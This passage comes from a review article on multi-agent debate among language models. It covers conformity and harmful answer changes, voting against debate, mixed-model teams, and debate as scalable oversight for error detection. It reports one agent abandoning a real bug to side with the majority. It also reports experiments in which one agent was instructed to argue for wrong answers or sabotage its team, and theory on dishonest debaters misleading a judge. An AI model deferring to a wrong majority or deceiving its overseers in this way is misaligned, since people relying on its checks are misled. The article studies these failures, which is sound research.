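| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
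| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

Debate never beat revising alone, although the gaps for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. The result for Qwen on GSM-Hard is the most precise because it comes from 1,017 problems instead of 100. In that test, agents did better after reading worked solutions to unrelated problems than after reading nine solutions to the problem they were solving. The unrelated solutions were coherent and may have contained useful patterns, but the relevant ones should have helped more.

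Agents also came to agree more when they revised their answers without any contact. On average, 58.4% of the Qwen agents gave the most common answer to a GSM-Hard problem before revising. This rose to 73.0% when each agent revised alone and to 83.5% when they debated, so more than half of the increase under debate would have happened without it.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones when they debated, 6.2% when they revised alone, and 7.1% when they read unrelated text. So here, too, the debate itself caused few of these changes.

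Ministral agents behaved very differently, abandoning 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard. They ended up agreeing less than when they worked alone, so conformity is a poor explanation. Unrelated text also cut the team's score, from 48.3% to 31.3%. Long prompts seem to have made the model's answers worse whatever they contained, and the other agents' solutions made them worse still. On 56% of the problems that Ministral solved alone but missed in a debate, a majority of the ten agents had started with the right answer, so a vote on the first answers would have solved those problems.

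### More helpful flips, but a worse vote

Qwen's agents changed wrong answers to right ones at a higher rate than right answers to wrong ones on both tests, and so did Ministral's on MMLU-Hard. The teams still did worse than agents revising alone.

One reason is that the two rates are percentages of different totals. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and 18.9% of their wrong answers to right ones. But about 60% of their answers were right, so each kind of change affected just under 8% of all answers, and the two roughly cancelled out.

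The other reason is the loss of independence, which is clear in Qwen's results on GSM-Hard. The average agent was right 56.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 54.0% after revising alone. Voting then added 7.0 points for the agents that had worked alone but only 2.7 points for the debaters, because the debaters shared more of their errors. Llama showed the same pattern on both tests. In all three cases, the average agent was slightly more accurate after a debate, but the group's vote was less accurate.

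Two of the paper's headline figures are less informative. The first is that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer. The appendix tables count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, including those that held it from the start. If the 85.5% includes them, it is weak evidence of conformity. The figure comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2% of agents already shared the most common answer before the debate.

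The second is a gap of up to 32.3 points between the team's accuracy and its oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer. The researchers describe this as correct knowledge that the group discards. But on MMLU-Hard, the gap was wider when agents revised alone than after a debate (21.0 points compared with 13.7 for Qwen). Ten varied guesses at a four-option question will often include the right one by chance, so a wide gap can mean only that the agents still disagree.

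The appendices extend the experiment to two other models. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, is larger but still scored lower on GSM-Hard with debate (58.6%) than alone (63.0%), despite reaching 96.5% agreement.

Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode flipped far less often, and its flips were mostly good ones. In the first exchange on MMLU-Hard, 3.3% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. The vote's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% with debate and to 87% with revising alone. The difference was three questions out of 100, and debate did slightly worse than revising alone on GSM-Hard. Still, the model made almost none of the harmful flips that make debate risky for ordinary small models.

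### Why a second look helped this time

Revising alone more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard, from 25.6% for a single first answer to 61.0% for the team. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, GPT-4's answers got worse when it reviewed them.

Voting explains some of the difference, because when one agent changes a right answer to a wrong one, the other nine can outvote it, whereas GPT-4 was working alone. But voting can't explain the whole gain. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so the revisions must have produced many right answers that no agent had at the start. The first prompt limited each solution to four lines and the revision prompt dropped that limit, so the agents may simply have needed more space to work out their answers.

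The effect of revision also depends on starting accuracy, so the same pattern of revision can hurt a strong model on an easy test and help a weak model on a hard one. Suppose a model spoils 7% of its right answers when it revises and fixes 19% of its wrong ones, which is close to what Qwen did in debates on GSM-Hard. If it starts at 95.5% accuracy, as GPT-4 did, it has few wrong answers to fix and falls to about 90%. If it starts at 25.6%, it rises to about 38%.

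### What reading the others adds

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a larger experiment. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered its first answer in three separate trials. In one trial it saw nothing new, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

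| What the agent saw | Answers changed (%) | Average agent right (%) | Vote right, all 4,900 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9 | 76.2 |
| Nothing new | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
| The others' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 |

More than a third of the answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone. Seeing the other agents' answers raised that share by about 10 percentage points, and seeing their reasoning raised it by about 4 more. Reading the reasoning made the average agent more accurate, but the group's vote was no more accurate than when the agents reconsidered alone. The reasoning corrected 107 of the group's answers and made another 107 wrong, and reading it took 57% more tokens.

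The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a different test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to reconsider. A debate prompt that tells agents to examine their solutions will therefore produce some changes by itself.

Hao and colleagues reserve the term "strict conformity" for agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer when shown only the answers, without the reasoning. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where an agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of these switches were probably also due to chance, since an agent that keeps its answer once might not keep it the next time.

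Hao and colleagues measured how often agents switched answers, adjusting for how many other agents supported each agent's first answer. When agents saw only the others' answers, those that started out wrong switched to an available right answer 33% of the time, and those that started out right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. When they also saw the others' reasoning, these rates rose to 40% and 32%. Seeing the reasoning therefore made agents more likely to switch, but hardly any better at judging when they should.

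This can be reconciled with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that correct reasoning moves agents towards the right answer more than incorrect reasoning does. They had removed the answers from the reasoning, so the argument was the only clue. An agent that sees the right answer may recognize it without needing the argument.

The number of peers who gave an answer had a much larger effect than their arguments. Hao and colleagues also set up cases in which they controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone agent with the right answer therefore seldom persuades the others. Among agents that kept a wrong answer that no peer shared, nearly half had no peer with the right answer either, so switching to a peer's answer would not have corrected them.

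To test the effects of confidence and argument, Hao and colleagues chose 100 questions on which GPT-4o had tended to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They showed each agent the right answer, presented as its own previous answer, and then a wrong answer from a single peer. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
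|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that solved nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The differences between the rows are more useful than the rates, which aren't typical because GPT-4o had already proved vulnerable on these questions. Claiming to be correct made almost no difference to GPT-4o and little to DeepSeek's model, but raised Qwen3-Plus's rate by 14 points. A plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three models.

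*The Cost of Consensus* offers little evidence on whether agents defer to confident ones. Its agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but they gave the maximum score to between 78% and 96% of their first answers, depending on the model, so one agent rarely stood out as more confident than the rest.

### Agreeing without changing an answer

Qian found agents whose positions were much harder to change. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines. Before each reply, the agent received instructions to be friendly and seek common ground, instructions to be hostile and look for weaknesses in the other agent's position, or no instructions about tone. The agent also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering.

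Tone had a large effect on this reported agreement. Depending on the committee, agents strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Their answers to the survey questions barely changed, however. An agent's last choice matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

In one exchange, two agents both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. One agent, given a hostile instruction, accepted the other's conclusion but objected to two of the supporting claims, that higher education is suitable for everybody and that people have a basic right to it. The other agent conceded both points and revised its explanation, but kept its answer. A reader who saw only the concessions might have thought that the debate had changed that agent's answer.

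These results are compatible with the high rates of switching found elsewhere. Hao and colleagues counted changes only on questions where the agents disagreed, while Qian's figures also include cases like this one, where the agents agreed from the start and had little reason to switch. Opinion questions also have no right answer, so an agent can accept a criticism and keep its opinion, whereas it has to change its answer if it accepts a correction to its arithmetic.

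How often an agent changes its answer probably also depends on the model. Qian's agents were recent models that reasoned before they replied, and they changed few answers. So did the reasoning model in *The Cost of Consensus*. But newer models aren't always steadier. When Hao and colleagues asked models to reconsider alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

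### Unanimous and wrong

Debate can make answers harder to check even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, because a checker can use disagreement between the agents to decide where to look. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that one exchange removes nearly all of this disagreement.

Seven agents, built on models from seven companies, debated whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow throughout, the agents were unanimous 39.5% of the time before the debate and 95.2% after one exchange. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4% over the whole debate. At the start, at least one agent disagreed with 16 of the majority's 24 wrong decisions, which could have served as a warning. After three rounds, all 22 of the majority's wrong decisions were unanimous.

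Shu then replaced one agent's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the agents are split four to three. Before the debate, the replacement corrected two decisions and made no correct decision wrong, but after one exchange it changed no decisions. Two corrections are very few, but the loss of dissent affected two thirds of the errors.

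To find out what had produced the agreement, Shu repeated the first exchange with different information. This comparison covers 280 pieces of code:

| What the agents saw before deciding again | Unanimous decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| First decisions | 43.2 |
| Nothing, only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2 |
| The others' real verdicts | 89.6 |
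| The others' verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 |

As with Qwen on GSM-Hard, most of the agreement came from the second look. The real verdicts added 6 points, and the reasoning added 4 more.

In the debates, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved to the majority that the agent had seen. Many of those agents would probably have moved the same way on their own, given how much agreement a second look produced. The random verdicts are better evidence of conformity. When agents changed their verdict after reading them, 89.5% moved to the random majority. That figure is also somewhat inflated, because most of the random verdicts were "correct" and most of the code was correct.

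In at least one case, an agent that had found a real bug dropped its objection, giving as its reason that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

Shu dropped 309 of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one agent's reply was unreadable. Most of these were contested, so the results describe easier cases. One model produced most of the unreadable replies, and the pattern was the same without it. In practice, it is better to run any outside check on the agents' first answers, before they read each other's work or even take a second look.

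### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce conformity have had small effects, and some have removed good changes along with bad ones.

One of the simplest ways to stop agents from deferring to an answer's author is to hide who wrote it. Shu's agents read anonymous messages in random order and still became almost unanimous after one exchange. Shu didn't test a version with names, which might have produced even more agreement, but anonymity clearly didn't preserve disagreement.

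Prompts haven't worked well either. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff only for a right answer, whatever the others said. Harmful flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

Prompting agents to be more agreeable lowers accuracy slightly, but prompting them to be less agreeable hardly helps. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who values harmony most. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA without these prompts. The best of 45 combinations scored 83.9%, a gain that could easily come from trying so many. The worst combination, two peacemakers, scored 82.0%.

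An experiment by Hao and colleagues shows the trade-off most clearly. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to give the prompt only to agents that were already right, accuracy among those most likely to adopt another's answer rose by 14.6 points. However, this method requires already knowing the correct answers, which would make the debate unnecessary.

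Limiting what agents read at least saves money. In *The Cost of Consensus*, token use fell by more than half when each Qwen agent read two randomly chosen solutions instead of nine. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.7% on GSM-Hard and stayed at 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. On both benchmarks, agents still did better when they revised their answers alone.

Choosing the solutions carefully seems to have more effect. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide, after each round, which of the other agents' solutions each agent should read. The program receives information about how similar the solutions are, but not whether they are right. A second program adjusts how much each agent's sampling can vary. They trained both programs on questions with known answers.

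With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 65.3% for standard debate and 66.6% for a vote among 16 answers. It used about 11,000 tokens per question, compared with 34,000 for standard debate and 24,000 for the vote. On four sets of general and scientific questions, it averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for standard debate and 66.9% for the vote.

These are by far the largest gains from any of the remedies, and they also appeared on tests not used for training. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 61.5% with standard debate to 73.5%, although the programs were trained only on GSM8K. It is less clear that reduced conformity explains the gains. The main results cover accuracy and cost, not harmful flips, and part of the gain came from the second program. The method also learned from known answers, while the vote had no training. A fairer comparison would be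 with a vote whose weights were trained on the same questions.

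## Do teams of different models do better?

Agents might repeat each other's mistakes less if they ran on different models. Mixed teams usually beat the average of their members, and some beat their best member working alone, though that is hard to do. But in the one large comparison that gave both methods the same number of model calls, a vote across a mixed team did slightly better than a debate among the same models.

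### Why copies miss each other's mistakes

Copies of one model learned from the same text, so if one learned something false from it, the others almost certainly did too. Sampling varies their wording and their occasional mistakes, but it doesn't give any copy information that the others lack.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyze this with a theory much like that of Hu and colleagues. An agent looks for the concept that best explains the question and treats every response it reads as further evidence. Suppose a model favors a wrong concept by 55% to 45% and reads six responses that are each 1.5 times as likely under that concept as under the alternative. Its belief in the wrong concept rises to about 93%. If copies of the same model wrote the responses, they contain little evidence that the reader didn't already have, but in the theory the reader still treats each one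 as new evidence.

Estornell and Liu prove that debate becomes less accurate as more agents share a misconception. They also prove that as identical agents are added, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. In an experiment, they showed models 11 responses and varied how many gave the same randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

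### Different companies, similar errors

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

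Being from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 points in the first set and 7 in the second. Accuracy had a larger effect in the first set. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate about 74%. So the more accurate models, which people would most want on a team, are also more likely to give the same wrong answer.

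Models probably agree on wrong answers partly because of how the questions are written. Test writers include tempting wrong options, and strong models mostly miss the questions where those options are most tempting. Whatever the cause, two agents with the same wrong answer have no disagreement to discuss.

### What mixed teams gain

Du and colleagues tested the first mixed team, Bard and ChatGPT, which solved more problems together than either did alone. In ReConcile (2023), different models discuss a question and then vote, with each vote weighted by the model's confidence. If two agents answer A with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and a third answers B with 0.9, B wins by 0.9 to 0.7, although A would win a plain vote. When agents nearly always report full confidence, as they did in *The Cost of Consensus*, the method becomes a plain vote again.

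Debate did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' main evaluation, but they got better results by mixing models. In their method, Heter-MAD, the software chooses at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent writes, so an agent can run on one model in the first round and the other in the next. Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 76.7% over nine tests with the mixture, 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% with Llama alone. The mixture also beat the better same-model team with two of the three other debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tried.

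The paper reports the first of these gains as 6.4% over the average of the two same-model teams. The gain over the better of the two is 3.2%. The gain came mainly from questions that one model's team got right and the other's got wrong. A vote across both models might have answered many of the same questions correctly, but the main results don't include such a vote.

GPT-4o-mini alone also did about as well as the mixed debate. It averaged 77.0% with a single step-by-step answer. On the seven tests that allow a vote, it scored 80.4% by voting among its own answers, compared with 80.0% for the mixed debate. The debate prompts didn't tell the models to think step by step, so a mixed debate with that instruction might have scored higher than GPT-4o-mini alone.

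*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between two models to decide how much discussion a question needs. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B answer separately, and the process stops if they agree. Otherwise they debate, and if they reach a deadlock or keep swapping answers, more agents vote. On GPQA, the method scored 54.0%, compared with 47.0% for a vote among Llama's answers and 41.9% for a vote among Qwen's. On CommonsenseQA, it scored slightly lower than the vote among Qwen's answers.

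These votes used only about three times as many tokens as a single answer, and the main comparison does not include a vote across the two models. Since HCP-MAD ends in a vote on the hardest questions, it is hard to tell how much the discussion contributed. In the same experiments, Heter-MAD averaged 79.7% over six tests, less than a point above a debate among copies of Qwen.

### The same mixed team, voting

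Mixing models should make a vote more accurate even without discussion, because the models' errors are less correlated. A study therefore has to compare a mixed debate with a vote across the same models to show that discussion improves the answers.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting at an equal number of calls, using 80 three-model teams drawn from 19 small open models. Each team's debate took nine calls, and for the vote each model answered separately three times. Averaged over four tests, the vote scored 89.4% and the debate 88.4%. Debate won in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and test, though many of the others were ties. On a second sample of questions, the vote led by 0.9 points.

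Mixing models produced some large gains, but these didn't depend on discussion. In 19 cases on the knowledge tests, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

Discussion in mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% in teams made up of copies of one model. This fits the idea that a different model makes a better critic. However, some of the mixed teams' wrong majorities may have been easier to overturn, for instance when two weak models had outvoted a strong one.

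Debate did better than voting in a few cases. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% with debate and 93.2% with voting. Teams with four different models and a second copy of the weakest gained 2.8 points from debate on MMLU. Each result is statistically significant on its own, but with this many comparisons a few would be significant by chance. It is still possible that stronger models make better use of discussion than the small ones in most of these teams.

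### The best member on its own

Someone who can run several models can also just use the best one. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, teams of six debated, and half of each mixed team ran on one model and half on another. Across three pairings and four tests, the mixed team scored lower than six copies of its better model all 12 times, though often by only a point or two. These are the results for one pairing:

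| Debating team | Yes-or-no questions (% right) | MMLU (% right) | TruthfulQA (% right) | Arithmetic (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies of GPT-3.5 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 88 |
| Six copies of Llama 3 8B | 78 | 70 | 55 | 33 |
| Three of each | 82 | 73 | 56 | 76 |

All three mixed teams scored below even the average of their two same-model teams on TruthfulQA. Its questions invite common misconceptions, so a second model might seem most useful there.

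Self-MoA (2025) provides similar evidence about the mixture-of-agents method. It combines repeated answers from the best model instead of answers from different models, and this can give better results than mixing models.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Four different models answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. The researchers also ran Du and colleagues' debate method and a plain vote on independent answers. The tests included SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder than the other tests.

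| | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Vote without discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Free discussion | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 87 | 80 | 48 | 26 | 70 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

Free discussion scored lower than the best member on every test, but with 100 questions per test, only the gap on MATH-500 is large enough to be much evidence of a real difference. Discussion beat the vote on all five tests, which is some of the better evidence for discussion, though it used at least 24 calls compared with the vote's four.

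The results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest why the vote did badly. GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and the other three members 12.5% to 15%, so counting their votes equally lost most of GPT-5's advantage. Discussion recovered nearly all of it, presumably because the weaker models could recognize some of GPT-5's good answers. But GPT-5 alone did as well with much less computation. Another solution is to give stronger models' votes more weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted votes by each model's accuracy, voting's lead over debate grew from 1.0 to 1.35 points.

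Pappu and colleagues found that teams not told which member was the expert fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the share of questions that at least one member got right. They misreport these figures as the gap between a team and its best member when the team knows who the expert is. When the researchers used the answer key to tell each team which member was best on each question, the team beat its best overall member on four of the five tests.

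Their stronger evidence that teams waste expertise comes from an exercise in which the agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items, and the others were told which agent was the expert. The score is the total distance from NASA's ranking, so lower is better. The expert alone scored 14.8, but its team scored 25.4. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team scored 16.2, so discussion alone worsened the score only slightly.

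The transcripts show agents bargaining over facts. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was unimportant because the crew would be on the light side of the moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert, and so did larger teams. This exercise used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models may defer more sensibly.

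### Variety from a single model

Using several models is inconvenient, so researchers have looked for ways to get varied answers from a single model. The simplest way is to give each agent a different temperature. Ferreira and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to a vote.

A popular alternative is to give copies of one model different personas, such as a doctor and a lawyer. Ferreira and colleagues tested 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they measured how much its internal representations of the persona descriptions differed, then built teams of three that ranged from near-duplicates to the most varied combination.

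Giving the agents personas lowered accuracy, especially when the personas were similar. With three near-identical personas, accuracy was 4.3 points lower than in ordinary debate on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on CommonsenseQA. The most varied teams also did worse than ordinary debate, but by less. More varied personas didn't make the agents' first answers disagree more, so the personas seem to have changed how the agents approached a question without giving them different knowledge.

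Stronger models lost less with varied personas, and with Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested, the personas beat a vote on two tests. Roles that suit the question might do better than unrelated ones such as a Zen master, although telling a model to be a doctor doesn't give it medical knowledge.

Another approach is to select for variety after the agents have answered. Zhu and colleagues do this once, by starting the debate with the most varied of ten sampled answers. They found that debates gained more when the first answers differed more. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does it in every round, using a filter that passes on the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Agents also see the last vote and a measure of each response's uncertainty. Averaged over six tests, this method beat both standard debate and a majority vote with each of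 four small models, and its lead over the vote was 1.1 to 5.9 points. The result suggests that copies of one model often produce useful disagreement that gets lost among repeated answers in standard debate. It doesn't settle whether the method would beat a vote that used the same amount of compute.

### One unreliable member

A mixed team also depends on every member being trustworthy. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues replaced one of three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which either answered honestly or argued for wrong answers. The accuracy figures exclude the unreliable member's answers.

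| Team | Changes in the first exchange that ended in a wrong answer (%) | Final accuracy on hard mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 89 | 42 |
| Two copies and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 35 | 71 |
| Two copies and an unreliable gpt-oss-120b | 90 | 22 |

Adding a different model raised accuracy by 29 points when that model was honest and lowered it by 20 when it was unreliable. On these figures, adding a model of unknown reliability raises accuracy on average if the chance that it is unreliable is below about 59%.

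Harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 14.8% of all answers. Their share of changes between right and wrong answers still fell from 89% to 35%, because changes to a right answer rose much more, from 1.3% to 27.3%. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from having a better third member, since the 71% appears to include the new model's own answers. The main results don't compare discussion with a vote by the same team, so they can't show how much of the gain came from discussion.

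Using two different honest models also helped teams with an unreliable member. With two honest copies of Llama and one unreliable copy, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 31% of the questions that both honest agents had initially answered correctly. Replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6%.

The damage was much smaller in the ranking exercises that Pappu and colleagues ran. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the team's ranking barely suffered. The agents' habit of compromising, which weakened an expert's influence, probably weakened the saboteur's too. A mathematics problem has no middle position to settle on, so an agent that gives in to a wrong answer gets the question wrong.

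## Does competition find more errors than cooperation?

Most studies of competitive debate compare it with a single adviser, and most studies of consensus debate compare it with a vote, so they don't show which incentive makes agents better at finding mistakes. In the most direct test so far, debaters told to win persuaded the judge to dismiss errors that both models had found on their own. Debaters told to cooperate did much better, but often little better than one model alone. The test also disadvantaged the competitive debaters in ways unrelated to their incentive.

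### Telling agents to disagree

A model that is confident in a wrong answer tends to defend it when it reviews its own work. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) call this "degeneration of thought" in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, and they address it by having a second agent contradict the first.

One debater answers the question. The other is told that it disagrees and is asked for its reasons and its own answer. They speak in turn, and after each round a judge decides whether the right answer has emerged. If it hasn't after three rounds, the judge picks an answer from the transcript. Smit and colleagues later tested this method under the name Multi-Persona.

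Liang and colleagues tested debate on 200 puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 meter per second and down it at 3. Her average speed seems to be 2 meters per second, but it is 1.5, because if the hill is d meters long, she covers 2d meters in d + d/3 seconds. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of the puzzles alone, 27.5% with self-criticism, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate.

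The lead over the vote is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be luck. The vote may also have been weak because the paper gives a temperature of 0 for its experiments. If that applied to the vote, the sampled answers would have been nearly identical.

Liang and colleagues found that encouraging agents to disagree improved their translations, but requiring disagreement on every point did not produce the best ones. They tested prompts ranging from required consensus on every point to required disagreement on every point, using Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally. One such sentence seems to be about eating an enemy division but means destroying it. The researchers suspected that constant disagreement turns a debate into a contest. Their standard prompt told the debaters that they didn't have to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer.

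This fits Smit and colleagues' finding that agreement helped on medical questions and disagreement helped on trick puzzles. GPT-3.5's first answer to these puzzles was wrong 74% of the time, so an agent that contradicted it was usually right to object. The finding supports challenging answers that are probably wrong, but it offers little evidence about competition, since these debaters were told to disagree but had nothing to gain from winning.

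### Three incentives

*Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares kinds of debate by what each agent is trying to achieve. It adds collaborative debate, or ColMAD, to competitive and consensus debate. In collaborative debate, an agent succeeds by telling the judge something new that bears on the right answer, whichever side it helps, and the agents may go on disagreeing.

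Consensus debate and ColMAD are both cooperative, but the goal of consensus debate is agreement, while the goal of ColMAD is to find the truth together. In the concert problem, agents that only have to agree could settle on either 40 or 38.4. Agents that have to find the truth must work out which answer is right, and it doesn't matter which agent finds the mistake.

Chen and colleagues use game theory to argue that ColMAD should work best. They analyze each kind of debate at an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

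In the competitive model, both debaters are dishonest and have unlimited skill. The one defending the wrong answer can then sound as convincing as the one defending the right answer, so a judge who was 70% sure before the debate is still 70% sure after it. Economists call this outcome, in which the judge might as well ignore what the debaters wrote, a babbling equilibrium.

One argument against cooperation is that consensus keeps only the points both agents accept. If one agent notices that a response breaks one of its instructions and the other doesn't accept this, the objection is lost, even though it may be the most useful thing either of them wrote. A perfect judge can't gain from losing information, and becomes less accurate if the missing point mattered.

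In ColMAD, the judge sees everything, and the agents' messages contain new information by assumption. The result is a ranking of how often a perfect judge would be wrong:

ColMAD ≤ consensus ≤ first answers alone = competition

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A game can have several equilibria, and the calculation uses the worst one for competition and the best one for the other two. In a bad consensus equilibrium, the agents could agree on any answer, which would give the judge no information and make consensus perform the same as competition. In a good competitive one, a debater might expose the other's lie. The proof rules this out by assuming that skilled debaters' arguments carry no information about the truth, whereas the 2018 proposal rests on the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Khan and colleagues found that judges did learn from competing debaters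 when a program checked the debaters' quotations.

ColMAD's incentive also can't be used as a reward unless the right answer is known, because the reward would depend on how much a message reveals about that answer. In the experiments, the agents are only prompted to cooperate.

### Finding errors in GPT-4's answers

Chen and colleagues had pairs of models check GPT-4's responses to three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that met certain requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered. There were 140 responses for each task, and about 62% contained an error.

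ColMAD works as follows:

1. Each model checks the response separately. If they agree, that is the verdict.
2. If they disagree, each defends one verdict for two rounds. The prompt asks it to look for points the other missed, test both positions, quote evidence, accept the other's strongest correct point, admit a possible weakness in its own case and state its confidence.
3. A judge reads the arguments and decides.

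The agents take opposite sides before a judge, as in competitive debate. The main difference is that they are prompted to seek the truth instead of trying to win.

The main measure is the F2 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error. Recall, R, is the share of errors that the method flags. The formula is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

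This gives more weight to recall. A checker with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 81.8, while one with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 64.3.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B together scored 83.5 with ColMAD, 82.1 with consensus debate and 62.1 with competitive debate. The better of the two models scored 81.0 alone. With a weaker partner, ColMAD scored 79.4, so using the stronger model alone would have been better.

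ColMAD led consensus debate, the other cooperative method, by about 10 points in single runs reported in the same paper, but by only 1.4 points over ten runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but all ten use the same 420 responses, so the 1.4-point lead might not hold up on new ones. The 20-point gap between consensus and competition is a much stronger result.

### What the F2 score hides

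A program that flagged every response as wrong would score about 89 on this test, higher than ColMAD and about the same as the human checkers, who averaged 89.4. Because so many of the responses are wrong, F2 hardly penalizes false alarms, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

The published scores from the single runs are detailed enough to work out how many responses each method flagged. These are the counts for the mathematics task, where 87 responses contained an error and 53 did not:

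| | Errors found (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Right verdicts (%) |
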